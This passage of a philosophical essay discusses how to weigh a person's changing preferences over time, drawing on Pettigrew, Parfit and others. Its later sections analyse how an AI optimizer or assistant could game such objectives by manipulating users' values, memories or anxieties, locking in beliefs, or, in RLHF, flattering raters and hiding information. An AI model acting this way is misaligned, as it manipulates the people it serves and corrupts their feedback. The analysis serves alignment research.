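The comparison isn't exact, because Roshni's grandmother died still wanting her to go to university, whereas Blandine gave up her wish to be a musician. Pettigrew replies that Blandine's earlier selves never gave it up, but ceased to exist with their values intact, as the grandmother did. This reply relies heavily on treating a person's earlier and later selves as separate people. Someone who sees Blandine as a single continuing person could say that the sacrifices were hers and that she owes nobody anything for them.

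Larger sacrifices call for more weight. The obligation is stronger if the person sought the benefit than if she couldn't refuse it, though this doesn't change the weight. Pettigrew is less sure whether the size of the benefit matters. If two strangers spend an afternoon helping you look for your lost son, you don't seem to owe more to the one who happens to find him. But it also seems wrong to owe a great deal for a tiny benefit because it took enormous effort to provide.

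Robert Nozick objected to principles like this one by arguing that nobody may throw books into people's houses and then demand payment. Pettigrew answers that an obligation can exist even if nobody may enforce it. He also argues that people who do favours to put others in their debt are not making sacrifices, because someone makes a sacrifice only if she expects no compensation and would receive none even if her intentions succeeded.

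By this definition, Roshni's grandmother made a sacrifice only if she taught Roshni so that Roshni could choose, not so that Roshni would go to university. Pettigrew imagines that Blandine's past selves also worked hard to give her a choice, but this fits awkwardly with the rest of her story, in which she made her sacrifices to pursue music.

The definition prevents a person from gaining influence over her later selves by making strategic sacrifices, but an optimizer could plan the sacrifices for her. Suppose the optimizer could easily provide her with a musician's life. It could give her, as a girl, a passion for music and a generous wish to keep her future options open, then let her work hard for years. Her adult self would have to give some weight to the girl's love of music, even though the optimizer had produced that love to secure this weight. Pettigrew requires people to come by the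 benefit justly, and one could argue that a benefit gained through manipulation is unjust. But parents also encourage their children to love music, so we would have to say how the optimizer's influence differs from theirs.

### Future selves and fading connections

People usually care more about what happens to them next week than about what happens in thirty years. Pettigrew shows that the risk of dying before then can explain only a little of this preference. Suppose someone gets the same value from every block of chocolate, and would rather have one block today than two in a week. If the risk of death were her only reason, she would have to think she had a 50 per cent chance of dying within the week.

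Parfit's explanation is that connectedness fades with time. He thinks it is reasonable to care less about a weakly connected self, just as it is reasonable to care less about a stranger than about a close friend. Pettigrew extends this idea to the weights, so the weaker the connection between Aneri and a future self, the less weight she may give that self's rating.

Viganò, by contrast, argues that a self's moral worth doesn't depend on when it exists, so the present self may not use its power to stop a later self from living by its own principles. For example, a girl who hopes to become a professional athlete may train for that career, but she should also get an education that would let her change course. Viganò adds that a later self whose core principles have changed would be inauthentic if it carried out plans it no longer shared. This would count against Blandine joining the band to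 honour her past.

### Does discounting make a person exploitable?

The philosopher Arif Ahmed objects that weights based on connectedness leave a person open to exploitation, because connectedness fades quickly at first and then more slowly. Within an hour, a person forgets most of her passing thoughts and sensations. But a year from now, only lasting memories and traits will connect her with her present self, and another hour will hardly change those.

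Suppose, for example, that a woman gives chocolate a weight of 1 if she eats it today, 0.6 if she eats it tomorrow and 0.5 if she eats it the day after. She can have five blocks on Tuesday or seven on Wednesday.

| | 5 blocks on Tuesday | 7 blocks on Wednesday |
|---|---|---|
| Judged on Monday | 5 × 0.6 = 3 | 7 × 0.5 = 3.5 |
| Judged on Tuesday | 5 × 1 = 5 | 7 × 0.6 = 4.2 |

If she starts with a voucher for Tuesday, she will pay a little on Monday to exchange it for Wednesday, and on Tuesday she will pay again to change it back. She ends up with the five blocks she could have had without paying. This wouldn't happen if each day of delay multiplied the weight by the same factor, such as 0.6, giving weights of 1, 0.6 and 0.36, because she would then prefer Tuesday's chocolate on both days. Economists call this kind of weighting exponential discounting, and many of them think any other kind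 is irrational because it leads to reversals like hers.

Pettigrew rejects Ahmed's assumption that the way a person discounts the future should not depend on the date. Suppose nothing notable happens to Alice on 1 March, but her first child is born on 1 September. She will remember much more of 1 September the next morning than she will of 1 March the morning after that, so she has reason to care more about her next-day self in September than in March. But Pettigrew concedes that some people, whose days are all much alike, would be exploitable if they discounted by connectedness.

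He therefore denies that being exploitable makes someone irrational. Suppose a friend has spare tickets for two musicals, and a woman prefers *Hamilton* in the morning but *In the Heights* in the afternoon. The friend could charge her in the morning for the *Hamilton* ticket and again in the afternoon to swap it. She would have avoided this if she had preferred *In the Heights* all day. But if the friend had made only the morning offer, preferring *In the Heights* all day would have led her to choose the ticket her actual morning self liked less. Neither set of preferences gives better results in every situation, and there is no neutral standard for judging the results.

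Pettigrew contrasts this with inconsistent beliefs, which can lead a person to accept a set of bets that is certain to lose her money. In that case, we can judge all the bets by a single set of utilities. Some consistent set of beliefs would then do better than hers on average over all the bets she might face, whichever way the world turns out.

He needs this defence because his own rule often leads to reversals. Aneri may give most weight to whichever self is making the decision. Two days into her police training, she would then prefer a future with some autonomy at work. A few years later, she may prefer one with less.

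Pettigrew also says that a person has no reason to expect the pair of offers that would exploit her. This is reasonable if the offers come from friends with spare theatre tickets. But an optimizer that could predict how her weights would change, and controlled what she could choose and when, could make such offers repeatedly, and she would keep losing money even if she were perfectly rational.

### Equal weights and similar values

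Fixed weights would prevent these reversals, and Pettigrew thinks the only principled choice is to weight all selves equally. But someone who had to give a self fifty years away as much weight as her present self might feel that her decisions were no longer her own. He compares this with Peter Railton's worry that utilitarianism alienates people from their own concerns.

Pettigrew also raises what he calls the Stoic objection, that equal weights often favour changing one's desires to fit the world. Suppose someone in an oppressive society can either campaign for reform or learn to value the oppression. To reuse Aneri's figures, this person's past and present selves rate the oppressive society at 2, and all her selves would rate a reformed one at 6. Equal weights favour adapting if her adapted self would rate the oppressive society above 14, since (2 + 2 + 14) ÷ 3 = 6. Pettigrew finds this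 intolerable. We could give no weight to selves with immoral values, but this would not help in milder cases, where someone replaces her commitments with others that are easier to satisfy.

He therefore suggests giving more weight to selves whose values resemble the present self's. Only values that bear on the decision should count. For example, a future self's opinion of George Eliot as prime minister should not affect that self's weight in a choice of career.

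Pettigrew applies this to Fernando, who can make a binding commitment to give 10 per cent of his pension payments to effective charities once he retires. He wants to do this now, but he knows that when he retires he will want to give the money to his children. Because those later values differ from his present ones, he can give them less weight and sign up. If the older Fernando wants the money back more intensely, his preference counts more strongly against signing up, but his values are also further from Fernando's present ones and so get less weight. Pettigrew thinks that these effects balance out, so Fernando still signs up.

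Whether discounting stops an optimizer from steering the score depends on how quickly the weight falls as the later self's preference gets stronger. If the older Fernando's rating for keeping the money doubles and his weight halves, his contribution to the score stays the same. But if each doubling reduces his weight by only a quarter, his contribution grows by half every time. An optimizer could then overcome the discount by making the later self want something badly enough.

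### Fernando and Fernanda

In her *Review of Richard Pettigrew’s Choosing for Changing Selves*, Burri argues that Pettigrew's rule gives little practical guidance. If rationality requires only that the weights sum to one, Fernando can rationally either sign up or refuse. The advice about connectedness favours signing up, but Burri doubts that this is the right reason to do so.

In the published book, the older Fernando wants to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Burri also imagines Fernanda, whose values change in the opposite direction. Fernanda wants the portraits now but knows that when she retires she will prefer to give to charity. Weighting by connectedness favours her present self, which implies that she should commit the money to portraits. Burri thinks it at least reasonable to say that Fernanda's later values deserve more weight because they are morally better.

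Pettigrew could accept this, since he doesn't claim to have listed everything that bears on the weights. But Burri points out that countless other considerations might bear on them, so his book can offer only some useful pointers. She recommends it anyway, because she believes no work in decision theory can do much better.

Fernanda's case also makes it harder to learn from Fernando's. If we want him to bind himself, that may only be because we think charity is a better use of the money than pet portraits. The manuscript's version, in which the older Fernando wants to provide for his children, is a better test of whether closeness of values matters, because his later wish is much more respectable.

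A person with only rough guidance on the weights can still use her own judgement, but an optimizer needs numbers. If it could choose them itself, it would give all the weight in each possible life to the self who rated that life highest.

### Weights and manufactured stages

In a constructed example, an optimizer can change a woman's values. She rates the altered life at −5, but her altered self will rate it at 9. If the optimizer leaves her alone, she will rate her life at 6 throughout. If her original self has weight a, the altered life scores:

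−5a + 9(1 − a) = 9 − 14a

This is more than 6 whenever a is below 3/14 (about 21 per cent), so the result depends on how we choose the weights.

| How the weights are chosen | Original self's weight | Score of the altered life |
|---|---|---|
| Equally between two selves | 1/2 | 2 |
| By duration, if the original self lasts 2 of 40 years | 1/20 | 8.3 |
| Equally, if the altered period contains four selves | 1/5 | 6.2 |
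| By connectedness to the original self | 5/6 | −2.7 |
| By connectedness to the altered self | 1/6 | 6.7 |

If each self is weighted by how long it lasts, the optimizer benefits from acting early. It can gain by altering her after two years but not after ten, when the original self would have a quarter of the weight and the altered life would score 5.5. A child would be an especially good target, because nearly all of the child's life would belong to the altered self.

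Equal weights protect the woman if there are only two selves, but the optimizer may be able to change the number. Pettigrew assumes for simplicity that every possible course of events contains the same number of selves, and says a complete account would have to drop this assumption. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2021) suggests that a self might last from one change of preferences to the next. If so, the optimizer could alter the woman and then make three more small changes to her tastes. The altered period would then contain four selves who each rated the life at 9, and the alteration would get the higher score.

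The last two rows assume that the connectedness between the original and altered selves is 0.2. The self making the decision has a connectedness of 1 with herself, so dividing by the total of 1.2 gives her a weight of 5/6 and the other self 1/6. These weights strongly protect the original self before the change. But Pettigrew measures connectedness from the present self, so after the change the altered self gets the 5/6. If the optimizer altered the woman by mistake and then recalculated the score, the altered life would score higher than the one she had lost.

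The optimizer could also try to raise connectedness. If it changed only the values it targeted and left her memories, friendships and habits in place, a general measure of psychological similarity would barely fall. Pettigrew's measure of similar values would reflect the change, since it is based on the values that bear on the decision.

### Many small steps

Even when connectedness weights rule out a large change, they may allow an optimizer to reach the same result gradually. In another constructed example, a shift of size x in a person's values costs the self who undergoes it 10x² and is worth 3x to the resulting self. Staying the same scores 0. The present self counts fully, and the resulting self counts in proportion to her connectedness with the present one. (Dividing by the total, so that the weights sum to one, would not change whether a shift scores above or below zero.)

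| | One shift of size 1 | Each of ten shifts of size 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the self who undergoes it | 10 | 0.1 |
| Worth to the resulting self | 3 | 0.3 |
| Connectedness | 0.35 | 0.9 |
| Worth after weighting | 1.05 | 0.27 |
| Result | Refused | Accepted |

One large shift and ten small steps lead to the same final self, with the same connectedness to the original, since 0.9 to the tenth power is about 0.35. The original self would refuse the single shift, but each small step changes the person so little that the calculation favours continuing. Parfit's Russian socialist may have lost his ideals and become cynical in much the same gradual way.

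The example works because her dislike of a change grows with the square of its size. This seems plausible for someone who barely minds a slight change in herself but would be horrified by a complete one. If her dislike grew in proportion to the change instead, as 10x, it would be 1 for each small shift, more than the shift's weighted worth of 0.27, and she would refuse even the first.

She could also refuse the first shift if she knew where it led. Some decision theorists recommend sophisticated choice, which means predicting your later choices and taking them into account when you decide. Pettigrew illustrates it with someone who would like to spend five minutes on social media but knows that once he logs on he will want to stay for thirty. He doesn't log on, because he would rather skip it than waste half an hour. In the same way, the original self could compare staying as she is with becoming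 the final self, and reject the whole sequence. But she would have to foresee all ten shifts, and an optimizer that proposed them one at a time would have no incentive to disclose the later ones.

A designer could instead make the optimizer measure every shift from the original self. One shift would then gain 0.27 − 0.1 = 0.17. Two shifts would gain only about 0.09, because the loss to the original self would rise to 0.4 and the weighted worth to the resulting self to only 0.49. The optimizer would stop after one shift, but a woman who later had good reasons to change further would still have to satisfy her original self.

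### When someone else changes the selves

Pettigrew's book is about a person choosing on her own behalf, but his paper on autonomy considers choices that a government or a company influences. The philosopher L. A. Paul and Sunstein had noticed that a nudge can produce the approval that Thaler and Sunstein's test requires. Pettigrew gives an example in which he is firmly against adopting a child because he values his close friends and his work at a club for disabled adults. His government uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail until he agrees to adopt. Within months he loves the child so much that, when he learns what the government did, he is glad. The nudge passes the test but hardly seems compatible with his autonomy.

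The test resembles reasoning that Pettigrew criticises in his book, where someone decides to do something because she will be glad she did it. For example, Deborah has a virus that would give any child she conceived now a very high chance of developing an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, the risk will be gone. But if she conceives now, she will love that particular child and be glad she didn't wait.

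Pettigrew thinks Deborah's future gladness is irrelevant, because she would be comparing two lives as a self who exists in only one of them. He instead compares how highly she would rate each life if she were living it. Deborah would love either child, so her future ratings are equal, and her present preference for waiting decides the matter. By the same reasoning, the adoptive father's gladness shows only that he now prefers parenthood to his old life. It doesn't show how much he would have valued the old life if he had kept it, or what he wanted before the government intervened.

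The autonomy paper offers no replacement for the test, but two years later, in *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew looked for one in his own decision rule. The rule at least includes the person's original values, although the result again depends on the weights. Suppose the man rates his childless life at 6 throughout, but rates parenthood at 1 before the nudge and 12 afterwards. With equal weights, parenthood scores 6.5 and the nudge seems justified. If his original self has two thirds of the weight, parenthood scores about 4.7 and the nudge doesn't seem justified.

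The government's methods also don't affect the score unless one of his selves cares about them. If he hates manipulation so much that he would rate a life that included it at −10, the score with equal weights falls from 6.5 to 1. But a government that could make him love being a parent might also make him welcome the manipulation. If that raised his later rating from 12 to 23, the score would return to 6.5.

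Such interference may be hard to rule out directly by requiring respect for people's autonomy. On many accounts, a person's preferences are autonomous if she endorses them on reflection, but Pettigrew asks when she must endorse them. If she only has to endorse them while she has them, a contented addict may count as autonomous, and so may the adoptive father. If she must have endorsed them beforehand, many people who freely choose to become parents will fail the test, because they didn't yet endorse the preferences that parenthood would give them.

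It is also unclear whether autonomy belongs to each self or to the whole person. In Pettigrew's example, someone installs an app that logs him off social media after five minutes. This takes away an option his later self would have chosen, but it may help him, as a whole person, to live as he wants. Alice's request that her AI assistant refuse to order her fast food raises the same question. Refusing restricts the Alice who is hungry now, while ordering the food defeats the plan she made earlier. Pettigrew doesn't say which should take priority.

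## Can preferences held at different times be measured on one scale?

Every score calculated so far assumes that the 18 Aneri would give to life as a police officer and the 6 she now gives to conservation work are on the same scale. If they aren't, averaging them is like averaging a Celsius temperature with a Fahrenheit one. The assumption needs defending because the standard method of measuring utility works only within a single stage.

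Pettigrew describes this method, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. We ask Aneri which outcome she thinks is worst and which is best, and assign them any two numbers, such as 0 and 100. We look for a gamble between the two that she finds as good as the conservation job. If it is a 60 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 40 per cent chance of the worst, the job's utility is (0.6 × 100) + (0.4 × 0) = 60. If we had started with −10 and 10, the job's utility would have been 2. Both answers are correct, because her choices between gambles determine how the gaps between outcomes compare, but not the size of the unit or the position of zero.

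Other evidence suggests that the numbers reflect a real strength of desire. People hope harder for what they want more, and are more disappointed when they don't get it. The economist John Harsanyi gave the example of someone who risks his life to escape a despotic government that has barred him from higher education. We can be fairly sure that he values education highly. But a person's willingness to take risks might also change with age, so this evidence doesn't by itself give us one scale for a whole life. Pettigrew credits the philosopher R. A. Briggs with first raising the problem of comparing utilities between one person's selves at different times.

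### What each score needs

If every option contains the same stages, with the same lengths and weights, the stages' ratings need to share only a unit. Suppose two stages have equal weights and we add 10 to all of the second stage's ratings. Every option's average rises by 5, so the same option is still best.

A common unit is not enough if the choice affects which stages exist. With equal weights, Aneri's life in the police scored 7.3 and her life in conservation 6. Suppose we know the future police officer's unit but not her zero, so that her 18 could just as well be 12. The gaps between her ratings stay the same, but the police life now scores 5.3 and Aneri should choose conservation. Shifting the future conservation officer's ratings by the same amount would keep the comparison fair only if we knew that the two officers' zeros matched, and we don't. Pettigrew concludes that his rule needs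 a common zero as well as a common unit. The sum and the time average also need both when an optimizer can create stages.

For both kinds of average, the common zero can be anywhere. Adding up satisfaction over lives of different lengths also requires a zero with a real meaning, because it separates the years that raise the sum from those that lower it. If we raise the zero by 2, every year's satisfaction falls by 2:

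| Life | Sum | Sum with zero raised | Average | Average with zero raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years at 9, then 30 at 5 | 240 | 160 | 6 | 4 |
| 60 years at 5 | 300 | 180 | 5 | 3 |
| 400 years at 1 | 400 | −400 | 1 | −1 |

The 400-year life goes from the highest sum to the lowest, while the order of the averages stays the same.

Broome's zero, the level at which living on would be neither better nor worse for the person, has the right kind of meaning, but an optimizer could raise the total by lowering it. Suppose the designers find zero by asking the woman how bad a year would have to be before she no longer wanted to live through it. An optimizer could make her so afraid of death that her answer drops by 2. Each of the 400 years would then count as 3, for a total of 1,200. Using the answer she gave before the optimizer did anything would remove this gain, but it would mean judging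 her old age by what she thought of it when she was young.

### Imagining another self

Harsanyi proposed comparing people's utilities through empathy. Suppose Aneri knows her friends Ben and Camille well. She can ask herself whether she would rather be Ben with one outcome or Camille with another, and which gambles between such possibilities she would prefer. Her answers put both friends' utilities on one scale. Her preferences must match each friend's own, so if Ben prefers tea to coffee, she must prefer being Ben with tea to being Ben with coffee.

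Pettigrew doubts that he could empathise with his future self in the cases that matter most, though this might seem easier than empathising with a friend. He would have to judge, for example, whether losing his job now, as a man without children, would be worse than being a parent whose child loses a job. L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* that people can't make such judgements accurately before they have changed.

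### Giving every self the same range

The zero-one rule avoids the need for empathy by setting every self's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1. Pettigrew rejects it because imagining a new worst or best outcome can change someone's score for a thing they like no more or less than before. In Pettigrew's example, Michael keeps imagining new horrors and Kimmy keeps imagining new delights. Suppose each starts with outcomes ranging from 0 to 10 and values a lemon ice cream at 6, which the rule converts to 0.6. If Michael thinks of a torture he would rate at −10, his score for the ice cream rises to 16/20, or 0.8. If Kimmy thinks of a paradise she would rate at 20, hers falls to 6/20, or 0.3.

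Pettigrew accepts that some people who suffer a calamity soon report being about as well off as before, possibly because they now know how much worse things can get. But he thinks these reports reflect how they use the reporting scale, not how much they value their situation.

An optimizer using the rule could raise people's scores by frightening them with horrors and hiding better possibilities from them. It could gain even more by producing a self whose favourite outcome is cheap to provide. Suppose a woman most wants to conduct a great orchestra, and the best life the optimizer can give her rates 0.6. It could instead turn her into someone whose favourite life is one spent watching television, which it can easily supply. Her altered self would rate that life at 1. She wouldn't even have to like television much, because the rule stretches her preferences to fill the whole range from 0 to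 1 however weak they are. If her original self rates the television life at 0.1 and has a quarter of the weight, it scores:

(1/4 × 0.1) + (3/4 × 1) = 0.775

The rule does prevent the optimizer from gaining by making a preference more intense. If police work was already the police officer's favourite outcome, raising her rating of it from 18 to 40 would make no difference, because her favourite outcome counts as 1 either way. A scale that recorded how strongly each self cares would remove the advantage of creating weak, easily satisfied preferences, but it would let the optimizer gain by making preferences more intense.

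### Looking for something that stays the same

Another way to set a scale is to find two outcomes that each have the same value for both selves, and use them as fixed points, like the freezing and boiling points of water on the Celsius scale. The philosopher Jacob Ross suggested this for people who are unsure which moral theory is true. Theories based on rights may disagree about whether torturing ten people is worse than killing one, but Ross argues that they must agree about outcomes in which nobody's rights are violated. Two such outcomes of different value are enough to put the theories on one scale.

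Pettigrew shows that chocolate ice cream and lemon sorbet aren't good fixed points, even though Aneri's love of conformity won't change how much she likes them. A complete description of an outcome in which she eats chocolate ice cream includes her job, and she will value the job differently. Leaving the job out of the description doesn't help. Suppose the ice cream adds 1 to the value of any life. While she thinks the two careers equally likely, her utility for eating it is (0.5 × 3) + (0.5 × 7) = 5. Once she is a contented police officer, it is 18 + 1 = 19. If she says she values ice cream as much as ever, she can only mean that it still adds 1.

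The strength of Aneri's preference for ice cream over sorbet, in otherwise identical lives, may stay the same over time. That would give her earlier and later selves a common unit, but they also need a common zero, as the example of her careers showed. An optimizer could also distort the unit. If it secretly halved the strength of this preference and the designers still treated it as fixed, all her other preferences would appear twice as strong.

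Pettigrew's own proposal, the matching intervals solution, compares a change in her attitude with a gap she already recognised. Suppose that before joining the police Aneri rates police work at 2, conservation at 6 and life as a park ranger at 18. Later, as an officer, she makes two judgements:

- Police work has risen in her estimation by as much as the old gap between police work and being a ranger. That gap was 16, so she now rates police work at 18.
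- Conservation has fallen by as much as the old gap between conservation and police work. That gap was 4, so she now rates conservation at 2.

These two ratings fix the unit and zero of her scale. Pettigrew thinks asking people for such ratings is reasonable because they only have to compare differences, not sense the absolute strength of a desire.

A sceptic could object that this proposal assumes the comparison it is meant to supply. Gambles can measure the old gap between police work and being a ranger, because it lies within one stage. But the rise in her opinion of police work is a difference between ratings from two stages. If ratings from different stages can't be compared, there is no difference to match with the gap. The proposal therefore gives the sceptic no reason to think that these comparisons make sense, though it is still useful to someone who already believes they do and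 wants a practical way of making them.

The proposal also relies on what the person remembers or predicts. Aneri has to choose before she becomes an officer, so she must guess how her future self would compare the two attitudes. An optimizer could instead wait until she is an officer and tamper with her memory. If she came to believe her opinion of police work had risen by 32, her rating would be 34 and the equally weighted score of that life would be 12.7. Asking officers whom the optimizer had never influenced would remove the incentive to tamper, but only if their values had changed the way hers would.

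### Does a desire count for more if it lasts longer?

Even with a perfect scale, we would still have to decide how the length of time someone holds a desire affects its weight. Parfit imagines that for fifty years his two strongest desires are that Venice be saved and that he help save it. He works for this and pays regularly into a preservation fund. Then he develops a new passion and no longer cares about the city, and Parfit asks whether he should go on paying.

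Some desires are conditional on still being held later. Someone who wants to swim when the moon rises may want this only if she still feels like swimming then. But Parfit supposes that he wanted Venice to be saved even if he later stopped caring about it. If past desires count equally and longer ones count for more, this desire may outweigh his present ones. Multiplying strength by years, a desire of strength 5 held for fifty years scores 250, while a new passion of strength 20 scores only 100 over the five years he has left. It would then be irrational for him to stop paying to save Venice, although he will never want to pay again. Parfit presents this as an embarrassing result for people who think it rational to do whatever best fulfils all of one's own desires, not as his own view.

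They could reply that he must have changed his mind about what is worth wanting, and that a person may ignore desires he has rejected. Parfit finds this plausible for desires that depend on value judgements, but many other desires fade without any such change of mind. In another of his cases, he most wanted to be a poet between the ages of 7 and 24. He still thinks poetry just as worthwhile, but no longer wants to write it. Most people would find it hard to believe that he has a strong reason to write poems now.

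If a desire's weight grew with its age, an optimizer could gain by giving a child a mild wish for something it could easily provide sixty years later. By then the wish would outweigh much stronger recent ones. Counting each desire once, however long it lasted, would remove this gain but give extra weight to brief desires that recur. Over forty years, the addict's morning desire for a drug would count once if it is a single lasting desire, and 14,600 times if she has a new one each day.

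The summed score avoids both problems by multiplying satisfaction per year by the number of years. The total is the same whether we call the addict's craving one desire or thousands, and a desire adds nothing after the person has lost it. The optimizer could still raise the total by prolonging a desire that is already satisfied.

### Clock time and felt time

An hour in a dentist's chair can feel longer than an hour with friends. In *Welfare and felt duration*, Mogensen (2023) argues against measuring the length of an experience by how long it feels, on the ground that no known account of felt duration makes this measure plausible. The measure seems natural if lives go well or badly from the point of view of the people living them.

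*Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, a summary of the paper, goes through accounts of felt duration. Felt duration can't just be a belief about how much time has passed, since believing that a five-minute pain lasted six minutes doesn't make it worse. Valtteri Arstila and Ian Phillips suggest that an event feels longer when more conscious thought accompanies it. But the speed of someone's thoughts doesn't seem to make a pain worse in itself. Carla Merino-Rajme suggests that experience comes in separate frames, like a film, and that an event feels longer when it contains more of them. More frames might mean fewer gaps, so that pain fills more of the available time. The pain would then be worse because it took up more clock time.

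Jason Schukraft, who has studied how different animals experience time, defends the use of felt duration by comparing it with intensity. If the same electric shock hurts one subject more than another, we care about how much it hurts, not about the voltage. Mogensen replies that the comparison instead supports the view that when someone touches a hot stove, what matters is how long the pain lasts, not how long the hand was on the stove. We can still time that pain with a clock.

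Measuring time by the clock prevents an optimizer from raising the woman's score by changing how quickly her life seems to pass. Suppose felt time counted instead, and the optimizer made her ten years at 9 and her thirty years at 5 each feel like twenty years. Her sum would rise from 240 to 280 and her average from 6 to 7, although she was no more satisfied in any year.

If the person is a digital simulation, her sum measured by the clock could also be doubled to 480 by running her forty years at half speed, so that they take eighty. She wouldn't notice anything. Mogensen doubts the common view that the speed of the simulation can't matter because she couldn't tell the difference. If a constant pain lasts one second and an otherwise identical pain lasts two, each instant of the shorter pain can be paired with an instant of the longer one that feels exactly the same. On his account of indistinguishability,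 nobody could then tell the two pains apart, but the longer one is surely worse.

A commenter on the summary pointed out that slowing a processor's clock only lengthens the pauses between its steps, and suggested that a pause matters no more than a period of unconsciousness. If that is right, counting only conscious clock time would remove the gain from slowing the simulation.

### Does dividing a life into more stages change the score?

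The sum and the time average don't depend on where one stage ends and another begins. Thirty years at 5 contribute 150 to the sum whether they count as one stage or as two stages of fifteen years. But if each stage has equal weight, dividing the years differently can change the stage-weighted score.

The woman in an earlier example would rate a steadier life at 3 during her first ten years and at 8 during the other thirty, and her original life at 6 throughout. With two equally weighted stages, the steadier life scored 5.5 and lost. If each of her last three decades counts as a stage, it scores (3 + 8 + 8 + 8) ÷ 4 = 6.75 and wins. If we instead split her first ten years in two and leave the other thirty whole, it scores about 4.7. An optimizer that could draw the boundaries itself would raise the score by dividing up the periods in which she gave high ratings and merging the rest, without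 having to change her at all.

The philosopher Mark Johnston describes a more extreme version of this difficulty, which he calls the personite problem. According to perdurantism, a person is made up of parts that exist at different times, as a road is made up of stretches. On this view, the part of a person that exists from today until next spring also thinks and feels, and Johnston calls such shorter-lived things personites. Suppose someone spends three excruciating months learning Hungarian to enjoy a trip to Hungary. The personites that exist only during those months suffer but never go on the trip.

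Some philosophers deny that there are morally important personites, since they think a person is a momentary stage and nothing that lasts longer could be a duplicate of one. Noonan (2022) argues that Johnston's reasoning can be reworked to threaten this view too.

Longer lives contain more personites, and Johnston points out that if each one counted separately, helping an old person would do more good than helping a young one. Even if we count only unbroken stretches of whole years, a 40-year life contains 820 personites and a 400-year life contains 80,200. The first year of the 40-year life belongs to 40 of these stretches and the twentieth belongs to 420, so an optimizer that added up the satisfaction of every stretch would try to move a person's best years to the middle of her life.

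If time is continuous, every life contains infinitely many personites. Johnston argues that anyone who has helped one person would then have done an infinite amount of good and couldn't do any more. Longenecker, in *Is Consequentialist Perdurantism in Moral Trouble?*, answers that the same reasoning would prove that time can't last longer than a second, since a second already contains infinitely many moments. Both arguments mistakenly measure an amount only by counting the members of an infinite set.

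Longenecker proposes assigning good to each second of a person's life rather than to each being that shares it. The amount depends on the average well-being of the person and all her personites during that second. They normally have the same experiences, so a second at a well-being level of 4 counts as 4 however many of them there are.

We can repair the stage-weighted score similarly by weighting each stage by its duration, so that splitting a stage also splits its weight. The steadier life then scores 6.75 wherever we draw the boundaries between stages. But this weighting brings back the incentive to alter people while they are young.

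## Can a rule about which preferences count prevent gaming?

Even when a person's preferences at different times are measured on the same scale, an optimizer can raise the combined score by giving the person preferences that are easy to satisfy. Its designers could try to prevent this by counting only some of the person's preferences, or by limiting how far the optimizer may change them. Any such rule should be judged by how much gaming it stops and how much good it prevents the optimizer from doing.

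Carroll and colleagues examine seven rules of this kind alongside the real-time objective. They conclude that each of the eight either leads to influence that people may not want or is too cautious to be practical.

### Preferences at the start

The simplest rule counts only the preferences a person has when the optimizer starts. The optimizer then gains nothing by changing people so that they later approve of what it did. For example, the woman who rates an altered life at −5 now would rate it at 9 once altered. Under this rule the altered life scores −5 and her present life scores 6, so the optimizer does not alter her.

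But the optimizer may still change her if that gets her what she wants now. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it doesn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would come to dislike the life and rate it at −10 per step.

Suppose Derek now rates each step as a poet at 10 and each step of his present life at 0 (both figures are illustrative). Ten steps as a poet score 100 by his initial preferences and −100 by the preferences he would have as a poet. The assistant therefore makes him a poet and keeps encouraging him to remain one. The initial score would still be 100 even if he came to rate a poet's life at −1,000 a step.

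A defender could reply that Derek accepted this risk, since he wanted to be a poet even if it made him unhappy. That reply is reasonable for a hard year, but less convincing when he has lost the ambition and his assistant holds him to it for decades.

In another of the paper's examples, a man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, so he rates his situation at −1. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for. An AI system can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three and drinks two. That result scores a perfect 0 under his initial preferences, but the anxious man rates it at −5.

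The rule can also cause lock-in, which means keeping someone's preferences the same when they would otherwise have changed. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system starts. If he lost his beliefs, the system would convert him back, even though he now objected. Asking him again every year wouldn't necessarily help, because if the system has kept him a believer, he will ask it to keep him one.

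In the kitchen game, a player who likes only plates might notice that she could raise the team's score by carrying an onion back across the room, with almost no effort. Delivering it would make her like onions more, and she would then spend time on a task that is worthless by her initial preferences. A robot serving those initial preferences would block her way to the first onion.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model lock-in in a population where everyone has a personal AI assistant. At each step, the assistant moves its picture of the user's values a fraction λ of the way towards her actual values. Its influence also moves her values a fraction α of the way towards its picture of them. (The full model adds the effects of friends, experience and chance.)

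Suppose experience has moved a user from 0 to 1 on some value, while the assistant's picture of her is still at 0. If α is 0.5 and λ is 0.1, the next step pulls her back to 0.5 and moves the picture to 0.1. With no other influences, the two converge on about 0.17, so she keeps one sixth of the change. If λ were 1, she would keep two thirds.

Tomašev and colleagues conclude that assistants that adapt may be preferable. But an assistant that adapts quickly will follow any change in a user's preferences, including changes caused by an optimizer.

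### Preferences at the end

Counting only a person's final preferences has some appeal, because people often understand their lives better in hindsight. In the clickbait example, a recommender that follows this rule shows ordinary news, whereas one that counts only initial preferences shows clickbait.

However, the rule gives an optimizer almost complete freedom to manipulate people. Converting Bob gives a higher score even if the process lasts only one step, because the believer he becomes rates the conspiracy material at 100. If the system had shown him nothing, he would have rated seeing nothing at 10. The altered woman's rating of 9 is also higher than the 6 she would have given her old life, and the rule ignores her earlier objection.

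In Derek's case, one of the policies that score best by his final preferences encourages him to write poetry at every step except the last. This seems to happen because stopping lets his old ambition return, so at the end he approves of years that he hated at the time.

Carroll and colleagues see a similar objective in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method of training chatbots. People judge a chatbot's answer after reading it, so the chatbot may get a better rating by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information.

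### Preferences on the natural course

The designers could avoid lock-in without rewarding manipulation by using the preferences the person would have had if the optimizer had done nothing. Suppose that, left alone, a woman would have a 70 per cent chance of caring most about her career at forty and a 30 per cent chance of caring most about travel. The career-minded woman would rate a certain job at 8, and the traveller would rate it at 2. A year in that job at forty scores (0.7 × 8) + (0.3 × 2) = 6.2, whatever the optimizer has made her want.

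This rule lets people change their minds in the ordinary way and excludes preferences from manufactured stages. But Derek still becomes a poet under this rule, because he would keep his ambition if the assistant did nothing. The rule also permits clickbait, because a user who had never seen any would never have learned to distrust it.

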